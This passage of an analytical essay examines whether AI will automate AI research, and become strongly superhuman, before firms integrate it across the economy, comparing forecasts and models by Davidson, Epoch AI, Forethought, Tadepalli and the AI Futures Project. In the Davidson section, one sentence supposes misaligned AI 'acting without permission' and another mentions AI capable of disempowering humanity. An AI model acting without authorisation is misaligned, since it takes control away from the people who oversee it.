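This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem. He had said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved enormously in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also thought AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry within about ten years. A view that allows so many outcomes is hard to refute, and Christiano complained that it shouldn't get credit for successful predictions either. The two struggled to find something to bet on because both expected fairly steady trends until near the end. They later bet on how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely to happen early than Christiano did. AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then favours Yudkowsky's side, but it is very little evidence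 about the economy.

Capability has also risen fairly smoothly on some measures, such as METR's time horizon. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows where on such a line the important changes happen. A model's average error in predicting text may fall steadily for years without indicating when the model will be able to invent a weapon or run a company. Steady progress so far can't rule out a threshold at a higher level of capability.

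The premise that weaker AI has almost as large an effect as stronger AI has much less support. By late 2026 AI could do some research-level mathematics, yet most executives saw no effect on their firms' sales per employee. Yudkowsky expected adoption to lag, and that has held up well so far, although regulation seems to be only part of the reason. Human review still limits the gains in programming, for example, which is lightly regulated. Firms may overcome such limits as they reorganise, as Christiano would expect, or AI may become strongly superhuman first.

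Recent revenue growth points towards the fast side of Christiano's test. OpenAI and Anthropic's reported revenue was a little over 0.1% of world output in autumn 2026, close to the starting point in the table, and had been growing much faster than threefold a year. But revenue may not track output closely because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, competition may leave AI companies with much less than the value they create for customers.

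Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve, but said he would see it as the beginning of Christiano's scenario if widespread use of AI had clearly caused it. In the tripling example, growth first passes 10% in year 5, only about 16 months before the start of the first year in which output doubles. Growth of 10% may also come too late to serve as a warning if, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues, the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates.

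## Could AI research be automated before the rest of the economy?

AI companies can use AI for their own research without waiting for outside customers to adopt it. They write the software, control the chips and employ the people best able to judge the results. If AI took over this research, it might quickly produce much stronger AI. This is the main way AI could become strongly superhuman before it takes over most work.

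AI research is also easier to automate than most work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, and an AI company has years of its own code and experiments from which a model can learn. The company pays its researchers so much that even an expensive AI could be cheaper. Research also allows for many more mistakes than work such as processing insurance claims, where most results have to be right. If an agent tries a hundred changes to a training method and one works, the company keeps that one and loses only the computing time spent on the rest.

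### How software could improve on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional chips. Suppose a company's AI learns to do the work of its researchers. The company runs many copies on the chips it already has, and the copies look for better algorithms. A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer calculations, so the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, which then look for the next improvement.

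The automated workforce could be very large from the start. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if models matched mid-level engineers, existing data centres could do the work of millions of such engineers. Probably fewer than 10,000 people research frontier AI today, so even one million AI engineers would give each of them a hundred assistants.

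Diminishing returns work against this. AI researchers have already made many of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and each further gain takes more effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Effort here means all the research done so far, and efficiency means how much useful work AI gets out of a chip. Let r be the number of doublings of efficiency that come from one doubling of effort. In the simplest version, which ignores experiments and duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes

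2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 44 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but the length of the first doubling matters at least as much for which threshold AI reaches first. If r is 0.8, there is no explosion, but AI still goes through five doublings and becomes 32 times as efficient in under four years, by which time many large organisations would barely have finished reorganising.

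Two reports from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimate r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) puts it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in image recognition. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these with other published estimates, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. All these estimates come from periods when people did the research, so they may not hold once AI does it.

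In March 2025 Davidson thought automating AI research would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and considered ten years in one possible, according to 80,000 Hours. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year. At that rate, three years of progress would turn ten million AI workers into about 270 million, each more capable than before.

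### The case for ordinary jobs first

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in detail against this scenario in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research and development (R&D).

Erdil and Barnett first argue that AI companies will earn more from automating ordinary work than from automating R&D. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute around 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, so R&D explains only about 20% of the growth. Investment in equipment and buildings explains around half. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The United States also spends about 20 times as much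 on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

Their second argument is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to use the chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say an elasticity this low would end the explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

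The standard formula shows why the elasticity matters so much. If chips and researchers have equal weight, the speed of progress is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K stands for chips, L for researchers and σ for the elasticity. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for researchers shrinks towards zero as their number grows. If K and L both start at 1 and K stays there, Y cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An unlimited supply of AI researchers could therefore make progress at most about five times faster at an elasticity of 0.7, 16 times faster at 0.8 and 512 times faster at 0.9. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

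Erdil and Barnett add that software efficiency and computing power for experiments have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, an explosion would be about as likely as not.

Erdil and Barnett also think research requires a wider range of skills than people assume. Of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all 14, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They therefore expect several highly disruptive waves of automation, which the public could hardly miss, before AI transforms science or economic growth.

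### Why economic value doesn't settle the order

Medicine is a poor guide to AI research because AI experiments are programs that run on chips and don't require anyone to prepare tissue samples. But AI researchers still have to plan long projects, operate complicated software and work with colleagues. Many other desk jobs require the same abilities, so Erdil and Barnett may be right that an AI able to run a research department could also run an insurance claims department.

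AI that could do both AI research and ordinary jobs would not start doing both at once. An AI company could use it for research immediately, while an insurer might need five years to reorganise around it. If the company built strongly superhuman AI within two years, that would still happen before AI took over most work. For AI to take over most work first, either AI that is good enough for ordinary jobs would have to arrive years before AI that can automate AI research, or progress from automated research to strongly superhuman AI would have to be slow.

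AI could take over all the work of AI researchers without bringing the economy noticeably closer to deep integration, because there are so few of them. If there are 10,000 and each earns $1 million a year, their pay comes to $10 billion, or about 0.02% of the more than $50 trillion that employers pay workers worldwide.

We also can't infer from the 20% figure how an AI company will use its chips, because it measures what R&D contributed to growth when people did it in the usual amounts. A company deciding whether to use more AI in its own research will care about getting ahead of its rivals, and it can sell AI for office work at the same time. Erdil and Barnett point out that companies capture only part of the benefit of their R&D, which weakens the incentive to automate it. This should matter less to an AI company that can keep its improvements secret for a year or two.

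### Would experiments hold AI research back?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson responds to the elasticity argument by doubting that an estimate from manufacturing applies to AI research. Such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Substitution also gets easier over longer periods, as firms find methods that use more of whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might find such methods in weeks.

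AI researchers could also get more out of each chip by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, an advantage with no obvious equivalent in, for example, washing machine manufacturing.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for about ten years. Researchers could therefore run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, although the number of researchers also grew rapidly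 and may have made up for some of the shortage.

Davidson also considers it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He concludes that the elasticity is probably between about 0.83 and 1, in which case chips wouldn't hold AI back much in the early stages. But this relies on an intuition about how much researchers could do with a fixed number of chips, which is what's in dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit on the speed-up.

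He estimates an overall 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite the shortage of chips. He defines an explosion as software improvements within a year that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training. A much smaller acceleration might still be enough for AI to become strongly superhuman before it takes over most work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by using much more computing power per employee. In the paper's first model, the companies did this, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips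 would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second model accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs. In this version, researchers need a number of near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive as the frontier has moved. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more experiments.

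The same data therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need chips for. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. In the second model, this assumption effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

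An elasticity of 1 between researchers and chips might still not be enough for an explosion. Adding researchers could speed up research without limit, but doubling their number without adding chips would less than double research effort. If chips account for two-thirds of the weight and researchers for one-third, effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), this adjustment cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Davidson thought returns were comfortably high enough at an elasticity of 1. The two sides therefore need to settle how much weight chips carry as well as how easily researchers can replace them. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets.

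### More capable or cheaper to run?

Another problem with counting AI copies as additional researchers is that it implies enough weak researchers can replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than he does.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, meaning how much of that work each chip does. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If people still have to do some of the tasks, they slow down the rest of the research even when AI becomes more efficient. And if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

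The estimate for efficiency is only just high enough. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms converts these into growth rates, and dividing one by the other gives

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli estimates the share of research tasks that AI can do from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to that length, and that research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

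All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is the more reliable result.

If that is right, the rapid growth of METR's time horizon is weaker evidence of a coming explosion than it seems. In Tadepalli's data, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months. If it now doubles every 3.6 months, AI meets the condition it already met by an even wider margin, but it is no closer to meeting the efficiency condition. The rate at which AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance matters more, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

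The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just more efficient at that task. If better judgement could make up for a shortage of chips, the model would understate the chance of an explosion.

Tadepalli describes two other papers from 2026 that examine the strength of the feedback. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it. It focuses on measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, without working out all the mechanisms behind the response. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, models AI as one sector in a wider economy where innovations in each sector can help the others.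 For example, AI might improve chip design, and better chips would then speed up AI research, an effect that an analysis of software alone would miss.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the evidence about automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

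Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic give a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how much of the work in each one AI does. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether Claude leads the categories it was rated as leading.

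If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% no faster than before, research would be about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). METR estimated in November that Anthropic's development had very roughly doubled in speed. That would require Claude to have sped up much of the work people still led, or to have taken over a good deal more since August, both of which are plausible.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

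Both companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead, but their figures wouldn't show a software intelligence explosion even if they were accurate. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, from twice the old speed to four times and then eight, without additional chips. A single estimate of twice the old speed can't show that, and AI companies have been adding chips throughout.

Released models do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index of overall capability rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's time horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as its 2019–2025 average, but most of that acceleration came early. The doubling time since 2023 was already 4.3 months in data that end in 2025, before Claude led 1% of Anthropic's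 research by the company's own measure. Released models also reflect research from months earlier, so a recent acceleration might not be visible yet.

AI's weakness at tasks without a clear right answer also shows up in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and companies have since released stronger models, but the result suggests that choosing what to investigate and judging the answer may remain human work for longer than writing the code. In Tadepalli's model, people would then slow the rest of the research.

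### If progress depends on chips

AI could still improve itself if software alone weren't enough. An AI company could use its revenue to buy more chips, which would let it train better models, run more copies of them, and earn more. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for this cycle is stronger than the evidence for the software one. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold.

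People who think chips matter most generally expect AI's capabilities and its effects on the economy to accelerate over five to 20 years. Those who emphasise software expect an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. The longer period would give other organisations far more time to reorganise.

Buying chips also makes AI companies depend on customers in a way that improving software does not. The largest potential source of revenue to pay for the chips is work that employers now pay people to do. Erdil and Barnett add that AI could greatly speed up the supply of chips only if companies throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably many of their suppliers, used it. It would then be harder for AI's capabilities to get far ahead of its use in the economy. Investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives, but probably only while they expect customers to follow.

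## What do formal models say about the order?

Several researchers have turned the arguments about chips, software and investment into equations, so that anyone can vary an assumption and see how the result changes. Three prominent examples are Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*. All three simulate how quickly AI becomes able to do more of what people do, but they don't simulate how long an organisation, such as an insurer, needs to reorganise its work around that ability.

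### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson published his framework in 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He ranks AI systems by effective compute, the number of calculations used to train them, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that can do all of them as well as a human professional.

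Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, but he allows for anything from 10 to a billion times as much. Astral Codex Ten, which explains the framework for general readers, calls the considerations behind this estimate hand-wavy. They include how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3, and how little brain size differs between more and less intelligent people.

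A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take almost six years if it grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one, because investors would spend more once AI proved valuable and AI would help with AI research. He expected AI to have automated 20% to 40% of cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of cognitive tasks overall, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, AI's help makes the time between AI being able to do 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks about 2.5 times shorter.

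To model how much the tasks that AI can't yet do slow progress, Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, close to the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett use in their case against a software intelligence explosion. He still gets a rapid acceleration in his central scenario, partly because he also models growth in the supply of chips.

He gave these probabilities for the time from 20% to 100%, assuming that AI reaches 100% by the end of the century:

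| Time from 20% to 100% | Davidson's best guess | If the last step needs 100,000 times less compute than he thought |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The shorter times look more plausible now than in 2023. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With faster growth, AI would cross any given gap sooner.

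Davidson expected superintelligence within one to twelve months of AI that matches professionals at everything. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to strongly superhuman AI. He reasoned that training a system takes far more computation than running it, so a company with enough chips to train the human-level system could run something like 100 million copies of it. If doubling the efficiency of AI software then took 4 million researcher-years, about a hundred times as much work as in the early 2020s, that many copies could do it in about a month, provided they could work in parallel without waiting for experiments.

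"Can readily do" describes ability, so, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a system counts if it is smart enough for the work, even if nobody has yet adapted it to a particular job or given it the equipment it needs. The three-year median is therefore a forecast about the share of work that could be automated.

Davidson judged deployment separately. If AI does what its developers intend, he weakly expected it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because firms take time to reorganise, workers resist, and people are wary of handing over decisions. He thought deployment could take longer if AI companies keep their chips for their own research instead of selling to customers. It could also go faster if superhuman AI wins regulators over, or if misaligned AI acts without permission.

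These estimates put superintelligence surprisingly close to the point when AI does half of all tasks. If the share of tasks AI does follows a logistic curve from 20% to 95% over ten years, it takes 3.2 years to go from 20% to 50%. Adding one year to the three-year median puts superintelligence about four years after AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks. AI would therefore be doing half of all tasks before superintelligence only if it were already doing 20% within about ten months of becoming able to, and firms have rarely adopted new technology that quickly.

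Davidson also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes capable of disempowering humanity. He equated $3 trillion with AI doing about 6% of cognitive tasks, although he expected it to be able to do at least 60% by then. The remaining 85% probability covers everything from slightly more than 6% of tasks to complete automation, so it isn't a prediction that AI will be deeply integrated into the economy first.

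### GATE

*GATE* (2025) uses a similar link between computing power and tasks but models the wider economy in more detail. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers" on each one. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Between the point where AI starts to matter and the point where it can do everything,

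f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (1 − log10(T/C)/G)

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, and f0 is that share at the start. C is the effective compute behind the best system, T is the amount needed to do every task, and G is the number of tenfold increases needed to get from the starting compute to T. If f0 is 5% and G is 4, the 10,000-fold gap that Davidson chose, AI can do 52.5% of tasks when C reaches one-hundredth of T, and each further tenfold increase in C adds about 24 percentage points.

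An imaginary planner in GATE then decides how much to invest and which tasks to automate, to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner uses AI for any task AI can do as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. The model makes it expensive to expand chip production or other equipment very quickly, but it includes no delay for redesigning procedures, retraining managers or settling who is liable for mistakes. GATE therefore does calculate the share of tasks that are actually automated, but it leaves out most of what would keep that share below the share AI could automate.

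Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that even under conservative assumptions the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the model, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, and much of it comes before AI produces much value, because the model's planner can foresee the eventual returns. If real investors were as farsighted, AI's capability could get well ahead of its use, because development wouldn't have to wait for revenue from customers.

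Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the model's behavior is unrealistic. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to developing AI. Users can make the planner uncertain about what AI will eventually be able to do, or have it ignore some of the benefits of research, and either change reduces investment. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the results are not its forecasts and are most useful for showing general patterns.

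GATE also lacks one of the two thresholds, AI that is far better than the best experts. Once AI can do every task, more computing power only adds digital workers, whose output GATE counts in human equivalents. So no choice of settings can show whether AI reaches that threshold before or after deep integration.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model does include superintelligence, but it covers little of the economy beyond AI companies. In the model, an AI is superintelligent if its lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This is the closest of the three definitions to strongly superhuman AI.

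The model begins with the automation of coding. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The choice is hypothetical, so AI can meet this definition without anyone losing their job. Next, AI acquires "research taste", the judgement to pick promising directions and learn from experiments, until it can replace the company's best researchers. From then on, AI improves itself. Progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, it slows until the company gets more chips.

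The creators originally estimated the date of the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this method because a single parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. METR suggested that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range of dates.

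By August the group had made such estimates its preferred method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define "coding uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If u is the current uplift, U the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder and d the time in which uplift minus one doubles, the remaining time is

d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

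Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which would mean reaching the target in about 21 months. But he considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible current uplift, and starting there would take 44 months. Much of the evidence for the higher value comes from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI was helping them rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would distort the starting point more than the doubling time.

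In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier because METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mother Jones notes that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. The forecasts are therefore sensitive to an uncertain estimate.

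In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three years. With his settings, the model gave 43% for three years. He went higher partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might automate chip production and the rest of the economy, and so speed up its own development. The August version of the model also accounts for the need to train a new system before a company benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

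Customer adoption appears in the model only as evidence of capability. One method for estimating when the automated coder will arrive uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. But the model has no equation for how much of an insurer's work AI does when superintelligence arrives. Its forecasts are also based on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down.

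### An illustrative race

To compare the two thresholds, we can add adoption to a timetable like Davidson's. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive and operational work at the start, that this share rises in a straight line to 100% over three years, and that strongly superhuman AI arrives at the end of year 4. Firms begin by using AI for 10% of the work it could do, and this percentage follows the logistic curve. The part of all work that AI does is then

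automated share = automatable share × share of automatable work that firms hand over

At the start, 20% of work is automatable and firms have handed 10% of that to AI, so AI does 2% of all work. What happens next depends on how long firms take to go from handing over 10% of automatable work to 90%.

| Time from 10% to 90% | AI's share of work after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | When AI passes half |
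|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 37% | 75% | 90% | Year 2.4 |
| 8 years | 18% | 37% | 50% | Year 4 |
| 15 years | 12% | 21% | 26% | Year 7.5 |
| 15 years at first, but the growth rate doubles every 2 years | 15% | 34% | 58% | Year 3.7 |

Integration comes first if diffusion from 10% to 90% takes less than eight years. This break-even time is twice the four years left before strongly superhuman AI, because the logistic curve is symmetrical and going from 10% to 50% takes half as long as going from 10% to 90%. AI can do all the work by year 4, so the order depends only on whether firms have handed over half of it by then. If strongly superhuman AI were ten years away, the break-even time would be 20 years.

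At the recent rate, firms' adoption of AI would take close to the break-even time. The growth in the number of American firms using AI implies that adoption would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, which would leave AI doing 45% of the work in year 4. But how much each firm uses AI seems to be growing more slowly than the number of firms using it.

Integration is more likely to come first under Davidson's probabilities than under a fixed timetable. If diffusion takes 15 years, AI needs 7.5 years to get past halfway. If superintelligence comes a year after AI can do everything, the rise from 20% to 100% must last at least 6.5 years for integration to come first. Davidson gave about a 40% chance that the rise would last more than five years and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten, so integration has a 20% to 40% chance of coming first.

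The starting point matters almost as much as the speed. If firms start by handing over a share s of automatable work, and strongly superhuman AI is N years away, the break-even time is

4.4 × N / ln((1 − s)/s)

With four years left, the break-even time is six years if s is 5% and almost 13 if s is 20%. Nobody has measured s, and the only rough guide to it is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is perhaps 0.54% of the world's wages for cognitive work. Suppose AI could do 20% of cognitive work. If each dollar of revenue replaced a dollar of paid work, s would be 2.7% and the break-even time about five years. If each dollar replaced $10 of work, s would be 27% and the break-even time nearly 18 years. A modest disagreement about how cheap AI is compared with people can therefore reverse the result.

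AI can also reverse the order by helping to install itself, but that help would have to come early. In the last row of the table, where diffusion starts at the 15-year pace and then accelerates, AI passes half of the work about four months before strongly superhuman AI arrives. If the growth rate took four years to double instead of two, AI would be doing only 38% of the work by then.

The race overstates how quickly firms integrate AI, because it assumes they hand over a newly automatable task as readily as ones they have been delegating for years. If delegation of each task instead starts at 10% when AI first becomes able to do it and then climbs, AI does 67% of the work in year 4 with four-year diffusion, not 90%, and the break-even time falls from eight years to about 5.6. Actual adoption probably falls between these two assumptions. A firm that has already connected its records to an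 AI system can often switch to a better model with little effort, but it may still need a new approval process before that model can refuse claims.

Some work may also stay with people permanently. If firms never handed over more than 80% of the work AI could do (Chen's midpoint), the break-even time in the original race would fall from eight years to about seven.

### Jumps, uneven abilities and bottlenecks

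All three models assume that capability rises fairly smoothly as computing power and research increase. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around human level at about 6%. A sudden breakthrough, which Yudkowsky considers possible, would make these calculations irrelevant. If a jump produced strongly superhuman AI after one year of the race, AI would then be doing only 12% of the work, even with four-year diffusion.

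The models also simplify AI's uneven abilities by mostly placing systems on a single scale. *GATE* acknowledges that doing existing tasks with less compute differs from making new tasks possible, but it treats algorithmic progress of both kinds as more effective compute. Davidson gives a historical reason to expect a long gap between partial and full automation. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods used didn't help automate the rest. If today's AI is similar, it could quickly learn a third of office work and then stall, giving firms decades to adopt it.

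Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that benchmark-based models may overestimate near-term progress. Naam finds that at OpenAI, the length of real assignments AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. But these assignments were part of AI research, so slow progress on them would delay strongly superhuman AI as well as the automation of ordinary jobs. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily make it more likely that AI will take over most work first.

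Bottleneck tasks could make firms wait even when AI can do most of a job. Suppose a job consists of five randomly chosen tasks, and an employer can hand it over only when AI can do all five. If AI can do 80% of all tasks, it can take over only about 33% of such jobs (0.8^5). At 90%, it can take over 59%. In the race, AI doesn't reach 80% until year 2.25, so most of these jobs would become automatable in the last few months before year 3, leaving firms about a year to act. Employers can also redesign jobs so that people keep only the tasks AI can't do, but Davidson notes that this usually takes decades and that a three-year takeoff would leave little time for it.

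*GATE* and Davidson's framework represent bottlenecks with a single number that stays the same as AI improves. *GATE* also ranks every task by how much computing power it requires, without separating cognitive from manual work. It assumes that AI with enough computing power can replace a plumber as completely as an accountant, even without a robot.

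## Will physical work be automated much later than cognitive work?

Deep integration counts only cognitive and operational work, so AI could reach it while people still did nearly all the plumbing, nursing and bricklaying. Full integration, in which AI and the machines it controls do most work of every kind, also requires robots. Physical work will probably be automated later than cognitive work, by anywhere from a few years to several decades, depending largely on whether robots become able to build more robots.

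### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors were under pressure to see, balance and grasp well for hundreds of millions of years, and our brains now do these things with little noticeable effort. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and we aren't very good at it, so it feels difficult to us and is easier for a machine to match.

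In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett suggest that the less people differ in a skill, the harder it will be for AI. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency combined to get from ordinary club player to world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so this wide range of ability suggests that evolution never selected for chess. By contrast, almost everyone can use a fork or assemble flat-pack furniture, and the best are only somewhat faster than the rest. If evolution has already brought nearly everyone to a high standard in a skill, AI has much further to go to match even an average person. Erdil calls this a tendency with exceptions.

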